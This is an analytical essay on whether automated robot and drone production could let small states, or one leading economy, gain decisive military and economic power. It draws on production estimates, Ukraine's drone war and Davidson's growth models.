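CATL's result is the most relevant, because its humanoids are making a part that other humanoids need. The connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag, which robots usually handle badly. But CATL's robots do only one task on one line. Rivière and Denain find that robots rarely transfer a skill to new objects or places without more training, and consider this the main bottleneck. A robot factory would need thousands of such skills, and new ones whenever the design changed.

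Robots' speed matters less than whether they can do every step. Rivière and Denain estimate that most robots are three to ten times slower than people. In August, Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) described the same problem in car plants. But a robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does almost as much as a person on an eight-hour shift. A robot that is ten times slower is like one that costs ten times as much, and the economy Binder describes would still double in one to two years if robots and computing cost ten times what he expects. His result can therefore hold even if robots are slow, as long as they can do all the steps.

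A self-replicating industry also has to build its factories, and construction is probably a larger obstacle than the assembly line. Construction robots can demolish, lay bricks or survey, but each does a single step, and building sites change too much for most robots to work on them. Construction makes up almost a fifth of output in the mix of industries that grows fastest.

### Parts and their suppliers

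A humanoid robot moves using actuators. An actuator typically combines a motor with a reducer, a set of gears that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. Each robot needs 20 to 40 reducers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) calculates, for each part, how many humanoids the world could build a year if all current output of that part went into them.

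| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that carry weight | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution position sensors | 1,250,000 each |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that even a hundredfold increase in robot production would hardly strain the supply.

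The supply of reducers limits production to about 30 times the number of humanoids built in 2025. Japanese companies are the established makers, but Chinese companies are undercutting them and benefit from being in the same industrial districts as their customers. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. They only have to be accurate to thousandths of a millimetre and don't require a clean room, so more factories could open fairly quickly.

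China produces 90 to 98% of the permanent magnets used in motors, according to Andreas Urbanski's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute. Urbanski, who used to work at Google and Airbus, writes that production of Tesla's humanoid stopped when magnet shipments stalled, and that the parts for a Western robot cost nearly three times as much as those for a Chinese one. From 29 December 2026, China will also require export licences for robot joints, large legged robots and robot software.

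China's weak point is computing. It cannot buy the newest chips from Nvidia, the American company that leads the field, so its AI developers have had to make their models run efficiently with less computing power. China can make nearly all of a robot's mechanical parts itself, while the United States leads in the chips that control it. However, a robot can work with an older chip more easily than it can work without magnets.

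### How fast humanoid production could grow

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They ask how many it could be making by the end of 2030, with people still running the factories. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck, especially with reducers.

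At the lower range, production doubles every 9 to 12 months, and at the middle one, every 6 to 8. That is as fast as Binder's economy, even without counting the help that robots could give in building more robots. But the humanoid industry can grow this fast more easily because it is tiny and can draw steel, machine tools and workers from the vast economy around it. A whole economy that doubled every year would have to supply these itself.

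Binder used this estimate to check his transition model's figure of 20 million robots by its fourth year. If production kept growing at the same rates for a fourth year, factories would have built 4 to 8 million humanoids in total on the clearly achievable path and 13 to 28 million on the plausible one. His figure is therefore possible, but only if the scale-up goes well.

Labour would not be a serious limit at this stage. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the factories needed to make 10 million humanoids a year, and that 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them looks low, because scaling up RoboFab's planned staff by floor area gives nearly 800,000, although a larger plant would use its workers more efficiently. China could easily supply either number, but a country of a few million people would need foreign workers or a slower start.

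### Behind in AI and ahead in industry

In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. The podcast also covers whether such states have a structural advantage. The evidence for the first claim is better than for the second.

An AI model can spread much faster than a steel industry. Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation, and so get similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. The best Chinese models are still some months behind, and American companies have better ones that they have not released, so the RUSI commentary overstates its case when it calls the gap between the two countries' models essentially closed. But a lag of months would matter little if China could put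 the AI to work in a much larger industrial base. It installs about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. If both countries' robot industries doubled every year from there, the United States would need a head start of more than three years to draw level.

That ratio exaggerates China's lead, because the two economies differ much less in size than in robot orders. The United States also leads in software for autonomous machines, through companies such as Waymo and Tesla, and it might refuse to share the most important AI. If robots needed that software to do useful work, China's factories would produce robots without capable software until Chinese developers caught up.

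China also builds factories faster. Denain and Rivière find that a new factory there usually takes 10 to 12 months, and can take as little as six, compared with two years or more for equivalent projects in most Western countries. In Binder's transition model, with half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years if factories take one year to build and 5.8 years if they take two. Western countries could narrow the difference by converting existing car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months. The electricity gap may be harder to close, because energy is the slowest of the important sectors to expand. In 2024 China added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States added 51.

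It is much less clear how much of this comes from authoritarian government. Such a government can overrule local objections to a power line or a mine. It can also make its people consume less, but in Binder's model this forced saving hardly speeds up the first doubling.

History does not show a clear authoritarian advantage either. In the Second World War, American tank production grew 4.5-fold a year after the demand shock and Soviet production grew 1.9-fold, according to Denain and Rivière's figures. The comparison is unfair to the Soviet Union, which was fighting an invasion on its own territory, but it shows that a democracy can redirect its industry very quickly when it feels threatened. It is less clear whether a democracy would do so in peacetime, before its voters saw any danger.

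A government might also choose the wrong things to build. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether advanced AI would make prices less important for running an economy. One listener replied that AI might do the calculations that markets now do, but would still struggle to find out what people want. That would be a bigger problem in planning shops and restaurants than in planning steel mills, whose customers are mostly other factories.

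The Chinese state supports the robot industry heavily but is far from planning it centrally. More than 200 companies make humanoids and compete fiercely on price. Investment in the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October, and one research firm expects at least 15% of the makers to fail or be bought within three years. Much of the money may have been wasted on robots that can dance but do little useful work. It may also have paid for suppliers and engineers who will be ready if the robots become useful, as happened with China's electric cars.

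### Fewer workers and more robots

China's working-age population has been falling since 2012, and Urbanski expects the workforce to shrink by at least a quarter by 2050, so new robots could simply be replacing lost workers. The Robot Report's figure of 166 robots for every 10,000 Chinese manufacturing workers implies about 122 million workers. If manufacturing lost a quarter of them evenly over 25 years, it would lose 1.2 million a year. China adds some 270,000 to 350,000 robots a year after scrapping old ones, so each would have to do the work of about four people to make up the loss. An arm that works day and night could conceivably do that, so at today's pace robots might keep Chinese factory output roughly level.

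China is gaining relative to other countries, though. Japan and Germany also have ageing populations, and both installed fewer robots in 2025 than in 2024, partly because they started earlier and already have about 450 robots per 10,000 workers. To match that density, China would need about 5.5 million robots, more than the whole world has now, so it has much more room to grow.

In an essay published by KKrVA, the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, Daniel Ekwall and two colleagues argue that China has replaced its advantage in cheap labour with a "robotic dividend", and that industrial power no longer depends on how many workers a country has. Their evidence is that China still leads in labour-intensive exports such as toys and textiles, although employment in labour-intensive work has fallen by 25% since 2011.

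Robots cannot explain much of that yet. Chinese makers of textiles, leather and clothing installed 5,700 robots in a year, 95% of the world total for those industries, but that is few compared with the millions of people who work in them. Other machinery and China's dense network of suppliers probably matter more. China, which has gained the most from robots so far, is also one of the two most populous countries. Its huge home market gives robot makers enough customers to cut their costs, while robot makers in a small state would have to find those customers abroad.

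A large country does not necessarily install many robots. India has more people than China, and its robot installations grew by 27% a year between 2020 and 2025, but they totaled just under 10,500 in 2025, about as many as China installs in eleven days.

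## Ukraine's drones: turning output into military strength with fewer people

The second step in Binder's argument about small states is turning factory output into military strength, and Ukraine is the best test of it so far. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine has fought a country with more than three times its population, using cheap drones to make up for a shortage of soldiers. The test is incomplete because people still build the drones and steer most of them.

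### How many drones each side makes

In late 2023, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a plan to make about a million drones a year. According to the RUSI commentary, Ukraine built around 4 million drones and ground robots in 2025. By July 2026, Zelensky was claiming 10 million drones a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). If both figures are right, output more than doubled in about a year, as fast as the economy in Binder's model. However, drone factories, like China's humanoid makers, can draw on a much larger economy around them.

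Most of the drones are small first-person-view (FPV) aircraft, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera and usually crashes into the target. In July, Zakharchenko (2026) gave a forecast of 6 to 7 million Ukrainian FPVs for the year in *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production*. In November, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, put the figure at 8 to 9 million in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026). According to Ukrainian intelligence cited in the same article, Russia planned to build 7.3 million.

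Both countries also make long-range drones that fly hundreds of kilometres or more. Ukraine builds about 300 a day and wants to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence told Katola (*Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, 2026) that Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year to exhaust Ukraine's air defences.

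| | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Relative population | 1 | more than 3 |
| FPV drones in 2026 | 6–9 million | 7.3 million planned |
| Long-range drones | about 110,000 a year | over 100,000 ordered for 2026 |
| Deliveries to the armed forces, compared with 2025 | 3.7 times | more than 2 times |

On these figures, Ukraine makes at least 2.5 to 3.7 times as many FPV drones per person as Russia. Population has therefore not determined output, even though people still assemble the drones.

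Nearly all the figures come from people with a stake in them. Zelensky says Ukraine could make 20 million drones a year if foreign governments paid for them, so a high estimate of current capacity helps his case. Ukrainian estimates of Russian production also support requests for aid. The claim that Russian deliveries have more than doubled comes from a Russian deputy defence minister, reported by the state outlet Sputnik in *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026).

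Some reports also present purchases as production. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, refers to a statement that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of almost 270%, and it covers only the drones the agency bought. The agency's purchases could grow faster than production if it took over orders that army units or charities used to place.

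The drones are cheap. A basic FPV drone costs several hundred dollars, and the Prytula Foundation, a charity, says the interceptor drones it buys for the army cost under $2,000 each.

Wealth has predicted drone output even less well than population has. By mid-2026 the Pentagon had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems ordered under its drone initiative, according to the RUSI commentary. The United States has far more latent power than Ukraine, but unlike Ukraine it has not had to fight for its survival with these weapons. Ukrainian firms now redesign their drones within weeks.

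### From drones to casualties

Ukraine's defence ministry says drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026. In September, drones caused 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties, or about 70%, according to *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, gives a higher figure of 95% in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), but this is the share of strikes, many of which miss or hit equipment.

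The ministry says it has video of every hit and that a government technology agency, Brave1, checks each one. This makes the count more reliable than a commander's guess. But units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for more drones and equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can. Video also can't always show how badly a soldier was hurt. The 70% share is probably a reasonable guide to how the war is fought, but the exact totals are less reliable.

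A simple formula shows how output turns into losses for the enemy:

casualties = N × a × k

Here N is the number of drones used, a is the share that get past jamming, nets and gunfire to reach a target, and k is the average number of casualties per drone that arrives. At the rate of the first ten months, Ukrainian drones would cause about 370,000 casualties in 2026. Dividing 6 to 9 million FPVs by that number gives 16 to 24 FPVs per casualty, so a × k is roughly one-twentieth. At $500 per FPV, each casualty would cost about $8,000 to $12,000. The estimate is crude, because other drones cause some of the casualties and many FPVs destroy vehicles or are still in storage.

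Doubling N doubles casualties only if a and k stay the same, and the enemy works to lower both. Firsov told RBC-Ukraine that Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war and now have two to four, which leaves fewer people for each drone to hit. h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026) reports 29,572 drone casualties in January, 33,989 in March, 27,072 in June and 32,739 in September. Casualties stayed almost flat in a year when the ministry received several times as many drones as in 2025. The two series cover different periods, so they can't be used to measure what the additional drones achieved, but nothing in them suggests that casualties rise in proportion to output.

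Russia has also replaced its losses. In June, Ukraine's commander-in-chief put the Russian force in Ukraine at 721,300, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Сирський розкрив, скільки солдатів РФ кинула в наступ в Україні* (2026). At September's rate, Russia would lose that many soldiers in under 16 months. By Ukraine's count, it has lost 1.58 million since 2022, more than twice its current force there. Drones have let Ukraine fight with fewer soldiers, but Russia's larger population still helps it keep fighting after losses that would have destroyed a smaller army.

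### What the machines replaced

Drones have taken over much of the work of artillery. An FPV drone can chase a moving target that a shell would miss, and reconnaissance drones let commanders follow movement along the front on screens instead of sending out scouts. Drones have also taken over many of the roles of tanks, which are now rarely seen. According to Rushton, drones can now find and hit almost anything within 20 kilometres of the front. Russian military bloggers estimate that a soldier on some stretches of the front survives for 20 to 35 minutes on average, CBS News reports in *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*.

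Machines have done some infantry work too. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes an assault near the town of Lyptsi in December 2024 in which Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade sent no soldiers onto the battlefield. Ground robots with machine guns, along with several kinds of aerial drone, overran Russian positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter. Soldiers piloted all of the machines remotely.

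Severini explains the choice as a trade-off between capital and labour. A robot may fight less well than a soldier, but a country that is running out of soldiers should still buy it, while a country with plenty of recruits may prefer to use them instead. This suggests that small states have the strongest reason to automate their armies first. They would not necessarily automate better, since a larger rival could adopt the same machines once they worked.

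### What still needs people

Firsov says Russia can take territory only by sending infantry. Nearly two years after Lyptsi, all-robot assaults are still not the normal way to fight. Fedorov's call in September 2026 for an "Army of Robots" was a proposal for the future.

Most drones still need operators because they depend on a continuous link to a pilot. Both armies jam radio signals, so both steer some drones through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them, which limits their range and movement. Fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers in Ukraine, but Severini writes that autonomy has only begun to affect strategy. Even if it spread, he expects people to keep maintaining, improving and training the machines. AI that could also do this work would bring Ukraine much closer to the situation Binder describes.

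Air defence is harder. Cheap interceptors can bring down propeller-driven drones such as the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed. But Russia plans to raise the share of faster, jet-powered drones in its drone strikes to half (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*). It is also expanding production of glide bombs (Rushton, 2026, *Russia significantly expands glide-bomb production, research shows*). These are heavy, winged bombs that aircraft can release from a safe distance, and FPV drones can't stop them.

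The interceptor missiles that can stop the most dangerous weapons are expensive and slow to make. In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used about half its stock of Patriot missiles, partly against drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Replacing them will take four to five years, according to the RUSI commentary. An automated industry might build such missiles faster, but it would need all their specialised parts, and it could not make up for a shortage of them by building a million FPVs.

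### Imported parts, allied money and permission

Ukraine assembles its drones at home but does not have a closed industry. Drone motors need the same Chinese magnets as robots, and Russia's manufacturers also depend on Chinese components. China could therefore, without sending troops, influence how many drones either side builds.

Money probably limits Ukraine's output more than factory space does, if Zelensky is right that foreign support could double that output. The defence ministry credits this year's increase partly to its partners. The European Union paid Ukraine €1.2 billion for drones and missiles on 7 October 2026, and another €15.4 billion of the defence support available by the end of the year was still unused, according to Powers. Russia appears to understand this dependence. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Intelligence Intercepts Russian Plans Until April 2027* (2026) describes a Russian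 plan to disrupt Western support during a "window of opportunity" that lasts until April. The source is again Ukrainian intelligence, which has a strong motive to warn donors.

In the winter of 2023–24 the US Congress held up military aid for months, and Ukrainian gunners had to ration shells. FPV drones made up part of the shortfall, but Ukraine still lost the town of Avdiivka in February 2024. Drones worked as an emergency replacement because Ukraine could build them quickly, which it could do only because the parts kept arriving.

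A state could build every part of its drones and still depend on a network that someone else controls. Ukraine's forces rely on Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and Severini notes that Musk denied them its use in waters near Crimea. The United States depends on SpaceX too. During the Iran war, a dispute over the price of the company's satellite service ended with each American drone costing twice as much.

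### Hammes's case for small states

In 2018, four years before the invasion, Hammes argued that "small, smart, and cheap" weapons would spread military power to smaller states. Researchers at the University of Virginia had printed an autonomous drone with a range of 20 kilometres for $800. At that price, he reasoned, an army could treat drones as ammunition, and having many weapons would matter again after decades in which the United States had relied on a few very advanced ones. He calculated that the country could buy 10,000 large strike drones for the price of one aircraft carrier and its planes.

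Hammes points out that, if it hits the right place, a shaped charge weighing about a pound can destroy an armoured vehicle, and a few ounces of explosive can set off a fuel tank or an ammunition store. Autonomous drones would not each need a pilot. China could already launch 18 large Harpy drones from one truck with a crew of two, so he expected ten trucks carrying smaller drones to launch thousands.

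Hammes concluded that these weapons would favour defenders, who can hide their launchers in buildings, bunkers or shipping containers, while attackers have to move and so reveal their positions. He compared this to the years between 1863 and 1917, when anyone who moved above ground within range could be killed cheaply and armies dug trenches. He argued that even small nations could become "very hard targets".

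The war in Ukraine supports Hammes's conclusion better than it supports some of the steps in his argument. Tanks have nearly disappeared from the battlefield, attackers move in groups of two to four, and a country with less than a third of its enemy's population has held most of its territory for almost five years. But most drones still need pilots, although Hammes wrote that the AI needed to replace them already existed in 2018. He also expected autonomous drones to be immune to jamming, but drones can still be jammed.

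His production estimate was also far too high. Printing the drone's body took about a day, and a new printer was a hundred times faster, so he reasoned that 100 printers could make 10,000 drones a day and 1,000 could make 100,000. Zelensky's figure for all of Ukraine was ten million a year, or about 27,000 a day. The printers made only the body, while most of the $800 went on the phone that steered the drone. A factory would also need motors, batteries, electronics and explosives, which these printers could not make.

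The advantage Hammes describes helps a small state avoid conquest, but Binder claims more for it than that. Drones have helped make Ukraine hard for Russia to defeat, but they also make it hard for Ukraine to recover the land it has lost. If cheap weapons favour the defender, small states become safer but no more able to impose their will on larger ones.

### Can a larger producer catch up?

Russia started more slowly with FPVs but copied the method. It plans to make about 3 million more of them this year than last (an increase of roughly 70%). It had earlier adopted Iran's Shahed, and it fired more than 50,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025. Zelensky says captured documents show that Russia has set aside $12 billion for jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Leaked papers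 from the state nuclear company Rosatom suggest that a new carbon-fibre plant could raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78% by 2029 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia's secret drone math*).

Hammes did not expect this from Russia, because he thought its stagnant economy and shrinking population would reduce its conventional threat to the West over the long term. His argument should have made him more cautious. If cheap weapons give a small country more military power than its resources would otherwise allow, they do the same for a large country with a weak economy.

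Even so, Russia has caught up with Ukraine in FPVs without clearly passing it. Ukraine's foreign money, head start and more urgent need to build have roughly offset Russia's advantage in size, but they would be unlikely to offset China's. The RUSI commentary repeats an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could, if ordered to, make nearly a billion armed drones a year, about a hundred times Ukraine's claimed output. The figure is speculative, and there might not be enough operators or targets for most of those drones. But if China used its capacity, a gap that large would leave a small state little hope of winning by numbers.

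### Would armed groups gain more than states?

*A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, published in The New Atlantis, argues that cheap drones with AI will weaken states because small groups can now attack targets deep inside a country. Its main examples are two operations from June 2025. Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in cargo trucks and struck bombers as far away as Siberia, using AI trained on photographs of an old bomber in a museum. Less than two weeks later, Israel launched drones from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites just before a bombing campaign.

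The essay predicts that governments will lose control of parts of the Middle East and Africa, where warlords or private companies might replace them. It also predicts that richer states will survive by tightening their borders and watching their citizens much more closely. Hammes also thought armed groups would benefit, so the two views differ mainly on who would gain the most.

Both of the essay's examples are operations by states with capable intelligence services. An armed group might manage a smaller version, and one successful raid could do enormous damage to a power grid or an airport. But even by the essay's account, Ukraine's raid did not change the fighting at the front. That fighting uses up millions of drones a year, and supplying them takes factories, steady imports and a large budget, which few armed groups have. Cheap drones therefore seem to help armed groups carry out raids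 and industrial states fight long wars.

Severini sees power moving to a third group, the companies that make and run the machines. A government could nationalise these companies but might lose the engineers who made them valuable. For a small state, the companies' power may be a more immediate concern than warlords, because the companies it depends on are likely to be foreign.

### What more output cannot buy

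Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia has thousands. Fear of escalation is one reason NATO countries have sent arms but no troops to fight, and making more drones would not change that. A large robot industry could probably help a state build nuclear weapons, but the state would still need uranium or plutonium, and nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have promised by treaty not to make them.

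Factories can't replace allies either, though they can reduce a country's dependence on them. Allies provide Ukraine with money, air-defence missiles and intelligence, and they want a say in what it attacks. In October 2026, US President Donald Trump publicly demanded that Ukraine stop striking Russian oil refineries. Ukraine had the drones to continue but had to weigh each strike against the support it might lose.

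Geography still favours large countries, though by less than it used to. Russia's size once protected its factories, but Ukrainian drones now reportedly reach targets 2,500 kilometres from the border. Ukraine is also one of the largest countries in Europe and can spread its workshops over a wide area. In a state the size of Denmark or Israel, an enemy's cheaper, shorter-range drones could reach all of the country's industry. Robots could rebuild a factory quickly, but not if the enemy destroyed power plants and ports faster than the robots could repair them.

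Robots would only partly remove a state's dependence on its people's will to fight. Severini writes that desertion and draft-dodging have occurred in this war, and that an army of robots would solve these problems because machines don't refuse orders. That would be a real gain for a state with few soldiers, but its people would still have to accept bombed cities, power cuts and years of lower consumption. If the government could no longer persuade them to do so, it would have to settle for peace on the enemy's terms, however many drones it had left.

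## The leading economy: whether one country could outgrow the rest

Russia's size gave it an advantage over Ukraine, but not a decisive one. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson argues that size could matter far more once machines build machines. The largest economy might grow faster than all the others until it produced over 99% of the world's output. Without attacking anyone, it would gain what Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. Davidson calls the essay speculative, and it does not cover the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

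### Growth that depends on size

Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate stay in the same ratio. Davidson expects growth after AGI to be superexponential instead, with a rising growth rate that would widen the gap. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and each economy speeds up as it grows.

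Suppose one economy starts at size 8 and another at size 1, and k is 0.00375, so the larger one initially grows at 3% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3% | 1.00 | 8 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 4.3% | 1.04 | 11 |
| 20 | 20 | 7.5% | 1.08 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 80 | 30% | 1.13 | 71 |
| 33 | 800 | 300% | 1.14 | 701 |

A few months later the larger economy's output becomes infinite and the equation breaks down. The smaller economy would not reach that point for 267 years.

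The gap can also widen without such extreme growth. Davidson imagines two countries that follow the same path, with the leader's economy 50% larger. At 3% growth, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when economies double every two years, it is seven doublings ahead and 128 times as large. In general,

ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

so a lag that hardly matters in a slow economy becomes enormous in a fast one. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces about 25% of world output and China about 20%, which puts the United States some seven years ahead at 3% growth. With yearly doubling, the same lag would make its economy more than 170 times as large as China's. But China has the larger industrial base, and if that is what drives growth, China is the one in the lead.

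In Binder's calculation, technology is fixed and the size of an economy does not affect its growth rate, so two automated economies would keep the same relative size. Davidson's argument therefore works only if a larger economy improves its technology faster. In an online discussion of the Forethought essay, he suggests that this could happen because whoever builds more machines learns more about building them. This is plausible for a country that gets all its technology from its own factories and laboratories, but no country does today. If the equation described existing economies, Britain's would be growing at about an eighth of the American rate.

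### Why a leader would need half the world's output

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. If the United States and Britain trade extensively, their growth depends on the size of their combined economy, and the larger trading bloc grows faster. If the United States had 25% of world output and tried to grow without trading partners, the other countries could form a bloc with 75%, which according to the equation would initially grow three times as fast. A country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

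A country that produces less than half of world output might try to reach half through separate deals with one partner after another. Davidson doubts this would work. The other countries could do without it, so it would have little bargaining power, and the obvious compromise is to split the gains so that each country's share of world output stays the same. The United States has not reached half of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

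However, the threshold applies only if the rest of the world acts together. A bloc with 75% of world output would have to include China, India and Europe, and the United States could offer any of them better terms to leave. A country might succeed with less than half of world output if the others were divided.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past 50% of world output. His precedent is the eightfold rise in Britain's share during the industrial revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1 to 3. Multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or about 73% of the total, and the same calculation gives China two-thirds. But a footnote in the Forethought essay says that Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. More than half of those four centuries came before the industrial revolution, and Britain's share was still far below 50%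 at the end. This is weak evidence that a country could go from 25% to over 70% within a few years.

An alliance would start closer to half of world output than any single country. Davidson adds up the shares of the United States (25%), the European Union (15%), Japan (4%), Britain (3%), Canada (2%) and Australia (1.5%), which come to 50.5%. If any one of them left, the group would fall below half, although other allies could make up for a small loss. Europe's share has also been shrinking, from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, according to the US Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026).

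The Council asks whether AI will divide the world as the industrial revolution did, though it leaves AGI out of its analysis. It also describes Pax Silica, an American partnership on AI supply chains that could be the start of a leading bloc and whose members include Japan and Qatar. It reports that the members' economies grew by an average of 2.5% between late 2022 and late 2025, against 1.1% for the G7. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of AI, because the average includes countries at very different stages of development, and the United States and Japan belong to both groups.

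### Goods that no country makes alone

A country with more than half of world output would still depend on other countries for some essential goods. For example, chip plants need machines from the Dutch company ASML to make the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace those machines.

Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be damaging, but thinks a leading country might accept the damage. In his example, every country's output falls to a third when trade stops. The leader would still have over half of the world's remaining output, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. He considers a gradual separation more likely. The leader might also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate a deal that let it keep trading and still pull ahead.

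This reply depends on both sides losing equally. Suppose the leader begins with 60% of world output. If its output falls to a third of its earlier level while everyone else's falls only to two-thirds, its share drops to 43% and it is no longer on course to win. Recovery could also take much longer than 19 months, because an economy that lacks chips can't double on schedule while it learns to make them. In the discussion of the essay, Davidson expects that even a company with superhuman AI would need many months to work around ASML. ASML could also wait and sell to the runner-up instead.

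Large economies have an advantage because they make more of what they need. In 1913 foreign trade accounted for about 8% of America's national product and 26% of Britain's, according to passages from the historian Paul Kennedy in *American economic history* (2005). But a country that trades little may still import goods that it can't replace with anything made at home.

### How quickly others could copy the leader

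The third objection, which Davidson finds the most convincing, is that a leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing methods. More recently, the developers of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training techniques. A country can guard its secrets, but if it sells robots around the world, it can hardly stop every buyer from taking one apart to see how it works.

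Companies make copying harder to prevent because they profit from sales that reduce their country's lead. When an American firm sells a robot abroad, it keeps the revenue, but engineers throughout the buyer's country can learn from the machine. The sale makes the United States richer but lowers its share of future world output. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block many such sales, which would cost American companies money and deny the robots to friendly democracies.

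Davidson thinks outgrowing the rest of the world would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and sees two ways it might happen. A small group might seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to control the economy. The more likely way is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states.

A single company might coordinate more easily than a country. Davidson imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest within nine months. He considers this plausible but unlikely, and the company's home government would have strong reasons to intervene.

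One reader of the Forethought essay objected that copying the leader's technology would be too slow to matter. Spies and engineers work at human speed, so if the leader's AI made technology advance a hundred times faster, a copied machine would be obsolete before anyone could build it. Davidson replied that copying would speed up too if the followers had capable AI of their own, but he conceded that they might not have it soon enough. He guessed that during a very rapid burst of AI progress, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster. But once that burst slowed, the followers would get AI about as good as the leader's, and they would have time to catch up if industrial growth still had years to run.

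Binder's timetable supports Davidson on this point. If an economy takes four to five years to double for the first time and then doubles about once a year, a follower six months behind ends up with about 70% of what it would otherwise have had. That is a real loss, but it would not make the follower irrelevant. If industry doubled every month, the same six months would put the leader ahead by a factor of 64. So the dispute is largely about how soon doubling times could fall from a year to a month, and nobody has good evidence that this would happen soon after AGI.

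### Where companies would build the robots

Davidson also argues that most of the robots would be outside the country that leads in AI. If the United States developed AGI first, it would have abundant AI to design and manage production, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to the owners of those factories. In his example, American AI instructs workers in Germany, who use German machines to build better robots there. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany too.

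A ban on selling AI services abroad would cost the American companies much of their revenue and could shift the business to Chinese competitors. If sales were allowed, a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but competition between several companies might leave most of the gains to the German manufacturers. Germany could tax the production in either case.

This is a good reason to doubt that a lead in AI would automatically become a lead in industry. It is less useful for judging who would hold power over the factories. A government can seize a plant on its own territory, but the AI supplier might be able to shut down the software that runs it. The reader who doubted that copying would matter also pointed out that European colonisers built factories, mines and railways in Africa and India without making those places powerful. Davidson called the comparison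 "chilling". Germany is a much stronger state than a colony, and its position would be better still if it could switch to another supplier's AI.

### Whether a winning bloc would hold together

Davidson's last objection is that if a bloc with 51% of world output outgrew the other 49%, the same thing could then happen within the bloc. If 51 equal members shut out 49 others, 26 of the 51 could later shut out the remaining 25, and so on. Members who foresaw this might prefer not to shut anyone out in the first place.

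Davidson gives four reasons why they might go ahead anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology might hold them together, or AI might help them make promises they could not break. If the winner was a single country, its government could stop any part of it from splitting off. He finds shared ideology and government power the most convincing.

Government power would not help an alliance. In his example, the United States accounts for 25 of the alliance's 50.5 percentage points, so it would need only one small partner to outgrow all the other members. Shared democratic values might reassure Japan or France, but both countries would probably also want to keep their own chip plants and robot factories.

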